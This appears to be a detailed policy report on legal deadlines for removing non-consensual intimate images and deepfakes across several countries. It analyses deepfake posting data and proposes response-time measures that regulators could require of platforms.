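expected posts in week t = w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + … + wₙxₙ(t)

Each x is the number of posts in one comparison section that week. The weights, w, cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Software picks the weights that make the weighted average match the number of posts in the deepfake section as closely as possible before the vote. The estimated effect is any gap between actual and expected posts after the vote.

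The gap might also arise by chance. To check, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section as though it were the deepfake section, and ranked all the sections by how much worse the predictions became after the vote. If the deepfake section ranks first out of 27, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

| Site and section | What the researchers counted | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
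|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
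| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

The 737 extra posts a week on Website A add up to about 17,000 over 23 weeks, more than a fifth of all posts in that section during the study. The 4chan gap is larger but statistically weaker, because with only ten sections the p-value could not have been lower than 0.10. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April, so the weeks around the vote are hard to interpret. Website B's "AI-generated" tag may include many pictures of invented people, and some users may have avoided the "Fakes" and "Celebrities" tags without posting fewer deepfakes.

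The closure of MrDeepfakes a week after the vote makes it impossible to isolate the Act's effect. Some MrDeepfakes users probably moved to the other sites, while the prospect of prosecution may have discouraged others. The gap of 737 posts a week on Website A could mean that people who had moved added 737 posts and the law deterred nobody, or that they added 900 and fear of the law prevented 163. The researchers also didn't subtract the posts that MrDeepfakes would have carried if it had stayed open.

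Even so, people moving from MrDeepfakes are unlikely to explain the whole increase. That site had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, and Website A alone gained more than five times that many a week. MrDeepfakes may have been much busier near the end, or its closure may have led viewers to start posting. Better image generators could also have increased posting in the deepfake sections without affecting the comparison sections.

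On Website A, the rise began in mid-March, around the time of a British deadline for platforms to assess their risk of hosting illegal content. Starting the analysis on 16 March gave a similar gap of 763 posts a week. The increase therefore doesn't depend on which start date the researchers use, but they can't tell which event caused it.

Nobody has confirmed why the service provider dropped MrDeepfakes. If it was reacting to the Act, the law helped take tens of thousands of deepfakes offline at once, a year before the 48-hour rule took effect. Many copies could still have reappeared elsewhere. MrDeepfakes itself had opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum.

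The researchers compare their results with events in 2018, when two large sex advertising sites closed shortly after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Within months, advertising on offshore sites had risen significantly. This supports their view that users move when a site closes. It doesn't show whether a removal deadline works, and their own data end more than seven months before the 48-hour rule applied.

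### The NO FAKES Act

The 48-hour rule doesn't cover a fake video of a politician giving a speech or a cloned voice that asks for money. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would extend notice-and-removal requirements to other digital replicas, meaning realistic imitations of a person's voice or appearance.

It appears to be the bill described in Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. The Senate Judiciary Committee had approved that bill by mid-June 2026. A few senators had raised First Amendment concerns but believed they could resolve them before a full Senate vote. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

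Many of these requests would be harder to judge than requests about intimate images, because reviewers may have to decide whether a fake speech is fraud or satire. The bill might also do less about scams than its supporters hope, since a removal procedure can't help until somebody recognises the scam and reports it.

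## Removal deadlines in Britain, the European Union, India and other countries

Since February 2026, India has given platforms two hours to remove a reported intimate image, compared with 48 hours in the United States. Australia allows 24 hours from a regulator's notice. Britain has passed a 48-hour limit that does not yet apply, and the EU sets no number of hours for these images. The limits run from different events, such as a report or a regulator's notice, so a shorter limit doesn't always mean an image is removed sooner.

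| Rule | Content covered | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Crime and Policing Act 2026 (not yet in effect) | Intimate images shared without consent, real or synthetic | Report by the person shown or someone acting for them | 48 hours |
| EU, DSA | Anything illegal | Sufficiently precise notice from anyone | "Expeditiously" |
| EU, terrorist content regulation | Terrorist content | Order from a national authority | 1 hour |
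| Germany, 2018 to 2024 | Content that broke any of about 20 criminal provisions | Complaint to the platform | 24 hours if plainly illegal, otherwise usually 7 days |
| India, amended 2026 | Nudity, sexual acts and impersonation, including morphed images | Complaint by the person shown or someone acting for them | 2 hours |
| Australia, Online Safety Act 2021 | Intimate images posted without consent, including altered ones | Notice from the eSafety Commissioner | 24 hours, or longer if the notice allows |
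| South Korea | Illegally filmed sexual images, sexual deepfakes and CSAM | Report or deletion request | "Without delay" |

The rules also differ in how they treat copies, what a company risks and how people can challenge a decision.

| Rule | Copies | Maximum penalty for a company | Ways to challenge a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Content the platform identifies as the same or substantially the same | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Complaint to the platform, with a fast track for people who reported an image |
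| EU, DSA | No general duty to search | 6% of worldwide turnover | Complaint to the platform, outside dispute body, court |
| EU, terrorist content | Further measures for services that terrorists repeatedly use | 4% of worldwide turnover | Court |
| Germany | None | €50 million | Second review by the platform, from 2021 |
| India | Large platforms are expected to match hashes | Loss of immunity for users' posts | Government-appointed appeal committee |
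| Australia | Only the material in the notice | A$825,000 at the 2025 rate | Internal review, tribunal |
| South Korea | Larger services must screen uploads against an official database | 3% of related revenue | Platform can block the image and ask the regulator to decide |

### Britain's 48-hour duty

The British limit did not yet bind platforms as of July 2026. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and ministers brought the section into force on 29 June, but the duty takes effect only once Ofcom has amended its codes of practice on illegal content, according to the July edition of *Digital regulation* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) was therefore premature in announcing that platforms were "now legally required" to meet the limit.

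Ofcom's *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026), issued on 29 June, listed companies' next steps but not the 48-hour duty. In September the trade publication Global Dating Insights reported that Ofcom planned to consult on the duty by the end of 2026. So the limit does not yet bind platforms in early December, and it may not for some time. Ofcom's hash-matching measure took effect 15 months after it was proposed in June 2025. At that pace, if a consultation opened this month, the 48-hour limit would take effect in about March 2028, though ministers may well press for an earlier date.

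Until then, a looser rule applies. Since March 2025, platforms have had to design their systems to minimise how long the most serious illegal content, including intimate image abuse, stays up, and to remove it "swiftly" once they know about it.

When the 48-hour duty starts, a valid report will have to identify the image, give contact details and declare that the image is intimate and shared without consent, that the person reporting is the person shown or acts for them, and that the report is honest. Ministers can add requirements by regulation. In its memorandum on these powers, the UK government suggests that experience may show a need to require particular evidence, to balance quick protection for victims against fairness to platforms and other users. Collecting such evidence would delay the start of the 48-hour period.

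The British rule on copies is broader than the American one, which covers only known identical copies. It also covers images that are "substantially the same", which could include screenshots of the student's fake. But a platform has to remove only the copies it identifies, and the section does not specify how thoroughly it must search. Search engines are also covered, and have the same 48 hours to stop people from encountering a reported image.

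A platform may refuse to remove an image if it considers that the image is not intimate, that the person shown consented to its sharing, or that the person reporting it has no right to do so. Reviewers can therefore lawfully reject a false report. The exemption doesn't seem to help a reviewer who still can't decide after 48 hours, because it applies only when the platform has reached a view.

Ofcom will judge a platform's systems rather than each late removal. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 valid reports in a year and misses the deadline for 100. Under the American rule, the FTC could try to treat those as 100 violations. Ofcom would have to show that the platform's systems were inadequate, which would be difficult if they worked 99 per cent of the time. The British approach is fairer to a company that makes occasional mistakes, but it offers little to the 100 people whose images stayed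 up past the deadline.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A smaller company with worldwide revenue of £50 million could therefore be fined up to £18 million, rather than £5 million. In serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it.

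Actual fines have been much smaller. The largest in Ofcom's June bulletin was £950,000, imposed on the provider of a suicide forum. 4chan, which hosts a board where most posts ask for sexual deepfakes, had been fined a total of £540,000 over its risk assessment, terms of service and age checks. None of the fines in the bulletin was for removing intimate images too slowly.

No manager commits an offence merely because an image stays up for 49 hours, although politicians and lawyers have described the Act as making managers personally liable. Ofcom must first investigate, publish provisional findings, hear the company's response and issue a final decision ordering the company to act on intimate images. Failing to obey that order without a reasonable excuse is a crime. According to the May edition of Osborne Clarke's *Digital regulation* (2026), this liability would extend to a provider's responsible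 officers. A separate section of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, makes a company guilty of an offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority.

The Act also lets ministers appoint trusted flaggers, whose reports would help platforms decide whether an intimate image is abusive. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) adds that ministers can set penalties of up to £3 million under the planned image register.

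### Ofcom's investigation of X over Grok

Ofcom opened its investigation into X on 12 January 2026, within weeks of Grok generating large numbers of sexualised images. The investigation covers, among other things, whether X removed illegal images swiftly once it knew about them. Eleven months later, Ofcom has not announced even a provisional finding.

On 3 February, Ofcom said its case could not include xAI, the company that makes Grok. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports that the Online Safety Act restricts what Ofcom can do about illegal images created with a standalone chatbot. The case therefore concerns the spread of images on X. The new Act lets ministers extend the rules to AI services, and they must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have already put forward draft regulations.

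Ofcom then tested the service itself. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), Ofcom's researchers planned to audit X and Grok in February and March using their own accounts and devices. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) also describes a fault that had little to do with Grok. Under certain conditions, accounts that had not proved their age could still see pornography on X. X fixed this after Ofcom raised it.

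On 14 October, Ofcom dropped the child-protection part of the case, without making a finding, to focus on illegal content. It hopes to publish another update before the end of the year. A final decision could be the first to show what "swiftly" means for AI-made intimate images.

### Why the EU sets no number of hours

Under the DSA, a platform that learns of illegal content must act "expeditiously" or risk losing its protection from liability. The EU's E-Commerce Directive used the same word in 2000. According to the DSA's preamble, the time needed to process a notice depends on the facts, the circumstances and the type of content. The same rule covers counterfeit shoes, libel and child abuse across 27 national legal systems, and a time limit long enough to examine a disputed libel would be far too long for a sexual deepfake.

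The preamble also says that very large platforms, especially pornographic ones, should process notices about real or manipulated intimate images rapidly and remove the images "without undue delay". This wording guides courts and regulators but sets no deadline of its own, so a victim in Berlin can't cite a fixed time limit for removal.

It may also be unclear when the platform knew. A notice establishes knowledge only if a careful company could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content was illegal. A notice about a nude photo may fail this test if the photo's legality depends on whether the woman consented.

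The EU gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after they receive an order. A national authority decides that the material is illegal before it sends the order, so the platform has nothing to investigate. Platforms must also keep a contact point for these orders, and a company that has never received one normally gets an explanation of the procedure at least 12 hours in advance. The European Commission counted at least 349 orders by the end of 2023 and found that platforms had usually obeyed in time. That is encouraging, but authorities across the EU issued fewer than 20 orders a month on average. A large platform can receive far more complaints about intimate images, and nobody has checked those complaints before they arrive.

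A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member countries until June 2027 to ensure that intimate images are promptly removed, including by allowing authorities to issue binding orders. It does not set a number of hours for removal.

### What Germany's deadlines achieved

Germany set fixed removal deadlines before the DSA replaced them. Its Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, applied in full from January 2018 until May 2024 to social networks with at least two million registered users in the country. Platforms had 24 hours to remove plainly illegal content and usually seven days to remove other illegal content. The offences it covered included some violations of privacy through intimate pictures.

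The law required platforms to publish figures every six months. These are the results for the first half of 2018:

| Platform | Items reported | Share removed | Share of removals made within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 21% | 76% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 27% | 93% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 11% | 94% |

The last column covers only the content that each platform agreed to remove, so it may overstate compliance. Nobody outside the platforms could tell how many of the rejected complaints were valid. The figures also start with the law, so they don't show whether removal had become faster than before.

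The European Commission has a longer series of measurements from its checks on a voluntary code, under which platforms promised to review most reports of hate speech within 24 hours. Platforms reviewed 40 per cent of test reports within that time in late 2016, 82 per cent in early 2018 and 90 per cent in 2020, but only 64 per cent in 2022. The early improvement happened across the EU, so German law can't be the only cause, although companies may have changed their procedures everywhere to satisfy Germany. The later fall suggests that companies easily neglect a promise that carries no penalties once attention moves elsewhere.

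### India's two-hour limit

India amended its rules for online platforms in February 2026. Since 20 February, platforms have had two hours, down from 24, to act on a complaint about nudity, a sexual act or impersonation, including "artificially morphed" images. They must also remove unlawful content within three hours of a court or government order, down from 36.

The two-hour limit applies to small services as well as large ones. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes more than four full-time staff, since a week has 168 hours. A forum run by two volunteers can't do this, so it must either let software remove whatever people report or accept sometimes breaking the rule. France's Constitutional Council considered 24 hours extremely short for judging hateful content, and two hours leaves less time to check whether a complaint is honest.

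A platform that misses the limit risks losing its immunity for what users post. This penalty could be severe, because it exposes the company to lawsuits and prosecution, but it depends on somebody bringing a case. Large platforms in India publish monthly reports on the complaints they receive and the action they take. The rules don't require them to state how long each removal took, so the reports can't show whether platforms meet the new limit.

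### Regulators as senders in Australia and South Korea

In Australia, a person whose intimate image appears online can report it to the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, without first complaining to the platform. The regulator often begins with an informal request. If it sends a formal notice, the platform, the hosting company or the person who posted the image has 24 hours to remove it.

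Those 24 hours do not include the time the regulator spends on a complaint before sending a notice. Suppose the student complains at 9 am on Monday, eSafety sends a notice at 9 am on Wednesday, and the platform deletes the image at 8 am on Thursday. The platform has complied within 23 hours of the notice, 71 hours after the student complained.

eSafety has put its success rate in getting intimate images removed at about 98 per cent. This is impressive, and probably reflects the weight of a regulator's request, but it doesn't measure speed. Nor does a notice always work. One man who had posted deepfakes of Australian women on MrDeepfakes told eSafety that its notice meant nothing to him because he did not live in the country. In September 2025, about two years after eSafety took him to court, a judge ordered him to pay A$343,500. The website had closed by then.

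South Korean law requires platforms to remove sexual deepfakes "without delay" after a report. If a platform can't tell whether an image is illegal, it can block the image temporarily and ask the regulator to decide.

A state-funded centre also sends deletion requests on victims' behalf. In 2024 it helped about 10,300 people and handled some 300,000 deletions, or about 29 per person. Of the people it helped, 1,384 were targeted with faked or edited images, more than three times as many as the year before. These counts show how much work one case can involve, but they do not measure how long each image stayed up.

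### When a deadline works

A deadline needs a starting event that neither side can easily dispute. An official order provides one because it has a sender, a recipient and a time of arrival, but a complaint from a member of the public often does not. In 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for reporting too few complaints. Facebook had made its NetzDG form hard to find, so many people used the ordinary reporting menu, and Facebook left most of their complaints out of its figures. That probably explains much of the gap between Facebook's 1,704 reported items and YouTube's 214,827.

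Somebody at the company also has to receive the order. Germany fined Telegram about €5.1 million in 2022 for having no proper complaint channel and no representative in the country to accept legal documents. The authorities had tried and failed to reach the company in Dubai. Telegram was more responsive to South Korea in September 2024, during the school deepfake crisis, when it removed 25 items within days of being asked and gave the regulator an email address for future requests. It was under unusual pressure at the time because French police had arrested its founder a week earlier.

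Large maximum fines have little effect if companies don't expect to pay them. The two German fines were for poor reporting and a missing contact, which are easier to prove than repeated late removal. The first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was also for transparency failures. To prove slow removal, a regulator needs the date and time of each report and each deletion, and the platform usually holds both.

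Published data can fill this gap only if they measure removals, because a platform can review reports faster without removing more content. In May 2026, X agreed to meet targets for reviewing British users' reports of hate and terrorist content and to send performance data every quarter for a year (Ofcom, 2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that X met the targets in the first quarter, but that Ofcom was still worried about how effectively X removed illegal content.

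### The time before anyone reports

Even a perfectly enforced deadline cannot shorten the time before the first report. If a post's views halve every six hours, removal prevents these shares of its views:

| First report arrives | Removed 2 hours after the report | Removed 24 hours after | Removed 48 hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 79% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 6 hours after posting | 40% | 3% | 0.2% |
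| 24 hours after posting | 5% | 0.4% | 0.02% |

India's limit would greatly reduce views of a post that someone reports immediately. But if the first report comes a day after posting, even a two-hour response prevents only one view in twenty.

The length of the deadline hardly matters on a page with a small, steady number of visitors. If the student finds her image on such a page after three weeks, removal within two hours would prevent 94.2 per cent of the first year's visits, and removal after 48 hours would prevent 93.7 per cent. A very short deadline is therefore most useful when an image is spreading fast and somebody reports it within hours.

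Many people learn of an image long after it is posted, and often by luck. IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn* describes a British woman known as Jodie, who opened an anonymous email about five years ago that directed her to a website where somebody had published sexual deepfakes of her with her personal details. The culprit turned out to be her closest friend. Under the new British and Indian rules, the removal period could hardly have started before she opened that email, because only she or someone acting for her could have made the report.

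## Which response-time measures regulators should require

Legal deadlines for removing intimate images start with a report or notice, so a regulator that checks only whether platforms meet them can rank two platforms in the wrong order. Suppose the same fake appears on platforms A and B. Platform A learns of it after 10 days and removes it 20 hours later. Platform B learns of it after 6 hours and removes it 40 hours later. Platform A is faster once it knows about the fake, but the fake stays up there for almost 11 days, compared with 46 hours on platform B.

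| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 240 hours | 6 hours |
| Response time | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| Meets a 48-hour deadline | Yes | Yes |
| Time online | 260 hours | 46 hours |
| Share of views before removal, with a 24-hour half-life | 99.9% | 73.5% |

Platform A responds twice as fast as Platform B, but the image stays up more than five times as long on A. If both platforms halved their response times, B would prevent a further 21 per cent of the image's views and A would prevent almost none.

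B's advantage depends on how quickly attention fades. With a six-hour half-life, both images get more than 99 per cent of their views before removal. With the 8.8-day half-life estimated for YouTube, A gets 57 per cent of its views before removal and B gets 14 per cent.

Platform A may not be to blame for all ten days, since the person depicted may not have known where to look. But a regulator that sees only the 20-hour figure has no reason to ask about the rest of the ten days.

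### The candidate measures

| Measure | Formula | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time online | Time by which half the images have come down | The typical case | How long the slow half takes |
| 90th-percentile time online | Time by which nine in ten have come down | Long waits | The slowest tenth |
| Share removed in time | Removals within the deadline ÷ all requests | Late removals, refusals and abandoned requests | Delay before the request |
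| Views before removal | Sum of each image's views from posting to removal | Exposure | Saved copies, and who the viewers were |
| Time to last known copy | Removal of the last known copy − first report of the image | Spread across accounts | Copies nobody recognised |
| Re-upload rate | Copies that went live within 30 days of a removal ÷ images removed | Whether blocking works | Copies on other services |
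| Reversal rate | Removals later undone ÷ all removals | Mistakes that somebody contested | Mistakes nobody contested |

The median time online is where the survival curve, which shows the share of images still up, falls to 0.50, and the 90th percentile is where it falls to 0.10. Images that are still up have to stay in the calculation, or a platform could improve its figures by never closing its hardest cases.

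The **share removed in time** depends on which requests are counted. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 requests in a quarter. It removes 600 images within 48 hours and 40 later, and refuses 160 requests. Another 150 people give up after the platform asks for more information, and 50 cases are still open when the quarter ends. The platform could divide 600 by the 640 removals and announce that it meets the deadline 94 per cent of the time, although it removed the image in time for only 60 per cent of all requests.

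Some of the refusals were probably right, so the 60 per cent does not measure how well the platform performed. A platform that receives many false requests should have a lower share than one that receives few. Publishing all five outcomes lets readers see whether a low share comes from refusals, slow work or people giving up.

Regulators should ask platforms how many views an image received before it was removed, which platforms can count without a model. Estimating how many more views the image would have received had it stayed up is harder and depends on the assumed half-life, so regulators should leave that to researchers.

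A re-upload rate of zero can mean that a platform blocks every copy or that it never looks for copies. The time to the last known copy also depends on how hard a platform looks, because one that searches harder will find later copies and report a longer time. Both measures are useful for tracking one platform whose matching methods stay the same, but they are poor for comparing platforms.

If a platform removes 1,000 images and restores 10 after 20 appeals, its reversal rate is 1 per cent, although half of the appeals succeeded. A platform that accepts no appeals reports a rate of zero. A better way to check for wrongful removals is to have new reviewers judge a random sample of removals without knowing the original decision, though they would have the same trouble judging consent as the original reviewers.

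### What platforms publish and what others have proposed

As of early December 2026, no platform appears to have published its removal times under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. On the day the 48-hour rule took effect, Techdirt proposed statistics for platforms to include in their regular transparency reports, and called the end of 2026 a reasonable date to start.

The list includes the number of requests, the shares the platform granted and rejected, the average time to takedown, the number of removals it reversed, and whether the people depicted were adults or minors. It also includes the number of different people the requests concerned, because a thousand requests about 900 people would suggest widespread abuse, while a thousand about 30 people would suggest that the same images keep reappearing.

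The list also includes how platforms count a request that falls under several laws. A nude selfie of a minor could belong in three or four categories, including CSAM and copyright. If a platform chose the category after it knew how long the removal took, it could keep slow cases out of its figures for the Act.

The proposal falls short because it measures time from the request, uses an average instead of percentiles, and leaves out views and reposts. Techdirt itself expects platforms to publish the average only if it is under 48 hours, which is a good reason to make publication compulsory.

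Truong and colleagues propose adding data to the EU's transparency database that would have exposed the difference between platforms A and B. Each entry would give the times of posting, detection or notification, and removal, along with simple indicators of reach, such as views, reshares and the account's follower count. Entries about the same account would be linked in a way that protects privacy, so that researchers could count repeat offenders. The plan's main weakness is that platforms fill in the existing fields unreliably, so new fields would need better checking.

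Current reports show why definitions matter. Within 24 hours, TikTok reviewed 88.7 per cent of the content that EU users flagged, according to a Social Media Today article on the company's hate speech report for the second half of 2025. This figure does not measure how quickly TikTok removed content.

Van der Sar, in *Reddit’s Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop*, writes that Reddit's latest report counts 465,803 items identified by copyright holders in the first half of 2026, of which Reddit removed 258,855. Reddit left up almost half of the reported items, and these figures don't include how long the others took to come down. Bans of whole communities for repeated infringement fell by 79 per cent, to 118. Reddit did not explain why, so outsiders can't tell whether its users behaved better or its enforcement weakened.

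### X's quarterly reports to Ofcom

X is one of the few platforms that has to show a regulator how fast it handles reports. The arrangement covers hate and terrorist content, not intimate images, but it is a useful trial of the method. On 15 May 2026, Ofcom (2026) accepted two targets that X had proposed for reports sent through its dedicated British form for illegal content:

- X will review reports within 24 hours on average, taking the mean over three months.
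- X will review at least 85 per cent of them within 48 hours.

Together, the targets still allow long delays. If X reviewed 85 per cent of reports in four hours each, the other 15 per cent could take an average of 5.7 days and the overall mean would still be 24 hours. A limit on the 95th or 99th percentile would close this gap.

The targets also measure time only until X reviews a report, so X could meet both while rejecting every report. Several people outside X took them for removal targets. In Ofcom's announcement, the head of Tech Against Terrorism welcomed "improved targets for removal times". Good Law Project, a British campaign group, told its supporters that X had committed to a mean removal time of less than 24 hours.

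X met both targets in the first quarter, but Ofcom (2026) does not appear to have published the averages or percentages in its October update. Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* adds that response times seemed to have improved on evidence from earlier in the year, and that Ofcom would check X's data with its own tests. Ofcom still doubted how effective X's removals were. The article infers that this was because users were reposting the same material, which is possible, but wrongly rejected reports could have caused the same doubts.

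If Ofcom had asked for the share of all reports that led to removal within 48 hours and the share X refused, it would have had figures on effectiveness as well as speed. It could then have checked a sample of the refusals.

### How platforms can improve their figures without removing images faster

The simplest way for a platform to raise the share of its removals that meet the deadline is to reject difficult requests as invalid. In the example of 1,000 requests, the platform removed 40 images late. If it had refused those requests, it could have claimed that 100 per cent of its removals met the deadline, although 40 more abusive images would have stayed up. The share of all requests that led to removal by the deadline would still have been 60 per cent, so platforms should publish that share.

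Restarting the clock with each new report is harder to notice. TikTok's EU hate speech figures cover 56,549 reports about 30,128 pieces of content, nearly two reports per item. Suppose five people report the same image, one each day, and the platform removes it a day after the last report. The response time is five days measured from the first report, three days averaged over all five reports, and one day measured from the latest report. A platform could choose any of these figures unless the regulator required it to measure from the first report.

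Measuring response time from the first report can be unfair if that report contained a broken link. Platforms could record both when somebody first complained and when the platform had enough information to find the image. If the gap were long for many people, the reporting form would probably be at fault.

Platforms can also lower their average response time by including easy cases. Van der Sar's *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, another article on copyright, reports that most of the addresses sent in November by the largest sender, Pornhub's parent company, were not in Google's search index. A search engine can close such a request at once because there is nothing to remove. If it counted these requests as successes, its average response time would fall without benefiting anyone. Platforms should report them separately.

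A regulator could prevent most of these tricks by fixing a few definitions in advance:

- The clock starts with the first report of an image through any of the platform's forms or menus.
- It stops when nobody can open the image, including through its direct web address.
- Refused, abandoned and open cases stay in the total.
- An image counts once, however many people report it and whichever law they cite.

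The last rule needs an exception for reposts. An image that returns after removal should start a new case, linked to the old one.

### How outsiders can check the figures

Fixed definitions don't help if the platform's records are wrong. Test reports can reveal such errors. The 2024 test on X that Hindi describes also revealed a difference between two forms that an overall average would have hidden.

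A small number of tests can miss frequent failures. A platform that misses the deadline in one case in seven would still remove the material in time in all of 20 tests about 5 per cent of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 20 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 60 tests, all passed. Each test needs a different picture, because a platform may remove all copies of one picture together.

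Testers also face a legal difficulty under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because a removal request needs a signed good-faith statement and an invented woman can't sign one. A regulator could run the tests itself or agree on rules with platforms in advance, as long as the reviewers didn't know which requests were tests.

An auditor with access to the platform's records could check the logged times for a random sample of real requests against the original messages and deletion records. The EU already requires its largest platforms to undergo independent audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) calls the resulting documents legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, built a searchable library of them. A few standard figures, reported in the same format every year, would be easier to compare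 than hundreds of pages of description.

Researchers also need the underlying data. Google's public copyright report stopped updating in early May 2026 and showed the same total of 17.9 billion addresses for seven months. Google was still releasing the raw data, which included another 3.4 billion addresses missing from the report.

British law now gives the regulator, Ofcom, strong access to such data. In February 2026, Ofcom demanded figures from Meta, TikTok and X on how many posts they had removed or made less visible and how many users had seen harmful content. The companies sued, and the High Court dismissed their case on 30 October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). Ofcom also asked for the number of internal appeals by British users, so its demand covers data for at least two candidate measures, views and reversals.

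The public may never see these figures. Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the court distinguished between information for Ofcom's own use and the transparency reports that platforms must publish. Ofcom can demand more for its own use, and the judges thought that publishing some of that information might be unlawful. A regulator can use unpublished data in an investigation, but victims, journalists and rival platforms can't use them to judge whether a company is slow, so publication needs its own legal duty.

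### Costs for small services and risks to privacy

X told the High Court that Ofcom's demand would cost it millions of pounds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*, reports that Meta objected to giving "wide-ranging and granular information" about seven services, and that Ofcom replied that it had already narrowed the request. These are claims made in a lawsuit about much more data than takedown times. Most platforms should already have the time of each post, report and deletion, so recording them in one place ought to cost far less.

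For a forum run by two volunteers, even that may be a burden, and the resulting statistics would mean little. If the forum receives ten requests a year and meets the deadline for nine, its true on-time rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Larger companies have this problem too when requests are rare. In *Government Information Requests*, Automattic promises median response times in hours for the social network Tumblr, but one of the tables for EU countries contains only eight requests.

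Small services could keep a simple log and show it to the regulator if asked, without publishing percentages. Services could start publishing once they receive, say, 100 takedown requests a year. Basing the threshold on requests instead of users would include a small pornography site that receives many requests and exclude a large knitting forum that receives none.

A site that ignores victims will probably ignore a reporting duty as well. For those sites, regulators or researchers would have to check reported pages every day, as Qiwei and colleagues did with copyright notices.

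Detailed data could also harm the people depicted. Publishing web addresses, as public archives of copyright notices do, would help people find the intimate images. Exact times and view counts can identify a well-known case even without a name. For example, an entry for an image with 45 million views in 17 hours would easily identify Taylor Swift. Platforms should publish totals, merge small groups, and give case-level data, without the images, only to approved researchers under secure conditions.

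The log is sensitive because it links a named person to a sexual image. Platforms could keep the times under a case number and delete identity documents once a case closes. Counting the people affected would require a link between requests from the same person, but platforms could store that link separately.

### Four measures to require

Regulators should require a small set of figures from every platform above the threshold:

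1. the median and 90th-percentile time online, with the same two percentiles for detection delay and response time;
2. the share of all requests that led to removal within the deadline, with the numbers refused, abandoned and still open;
3. views before removal;
4. the share of removals reversed, with the number of appeals.

The reversal rate is needed because a platform could improve the other three figures by deleting everything reported. It is the weakest of the four measures because many people never appeal, so a regulator should supplement it with the random re-checks. The measures for copies are better suited to investigations, where the regulator can find out how hard the platform searched.

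If all companies must publish the same short list of measures, they can't easily pick a flattering statistic, and auditors can check four measures more thoroughly than forty. Penalties should depend only on how quickly a platform responds to valid requests, because it has less control over how soon people find an image.

The hardest objection to answer is that platforms could improve two of the four measures by searching less. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 reported images in a quarter, with a median time online of two days and an average of 500 views each. It then improves its detection software, which finds another 200 images that have been up for 300 days and have 5,000 views each. Total views before removal triple, from 500,000 to 1.5 million, and the 90th-percentile time online jumps to 300 days. A competitor that didn't search for its old images would score much better on both measures,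 and journalists would probably criticize the platform that had searched harder.

Publishing separate figures for images people reported and images the platform found would remove much of this penalty. In the example, the 1,000 reported images would keep their median of two days, and the 200 old ones would appear as a separate group. Executives might still prefer not to publish figures for the second group.

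The full remedy would be to have people review a random sample of what a platform's users see, and estimate from it how much abuse the platform misses. This is close to impractical for intimate images. If one view in 100,000 shows such an image, reviewers would have to check a million views to find about ten. They would also face the same problem with consent and have to look through other people's private images.
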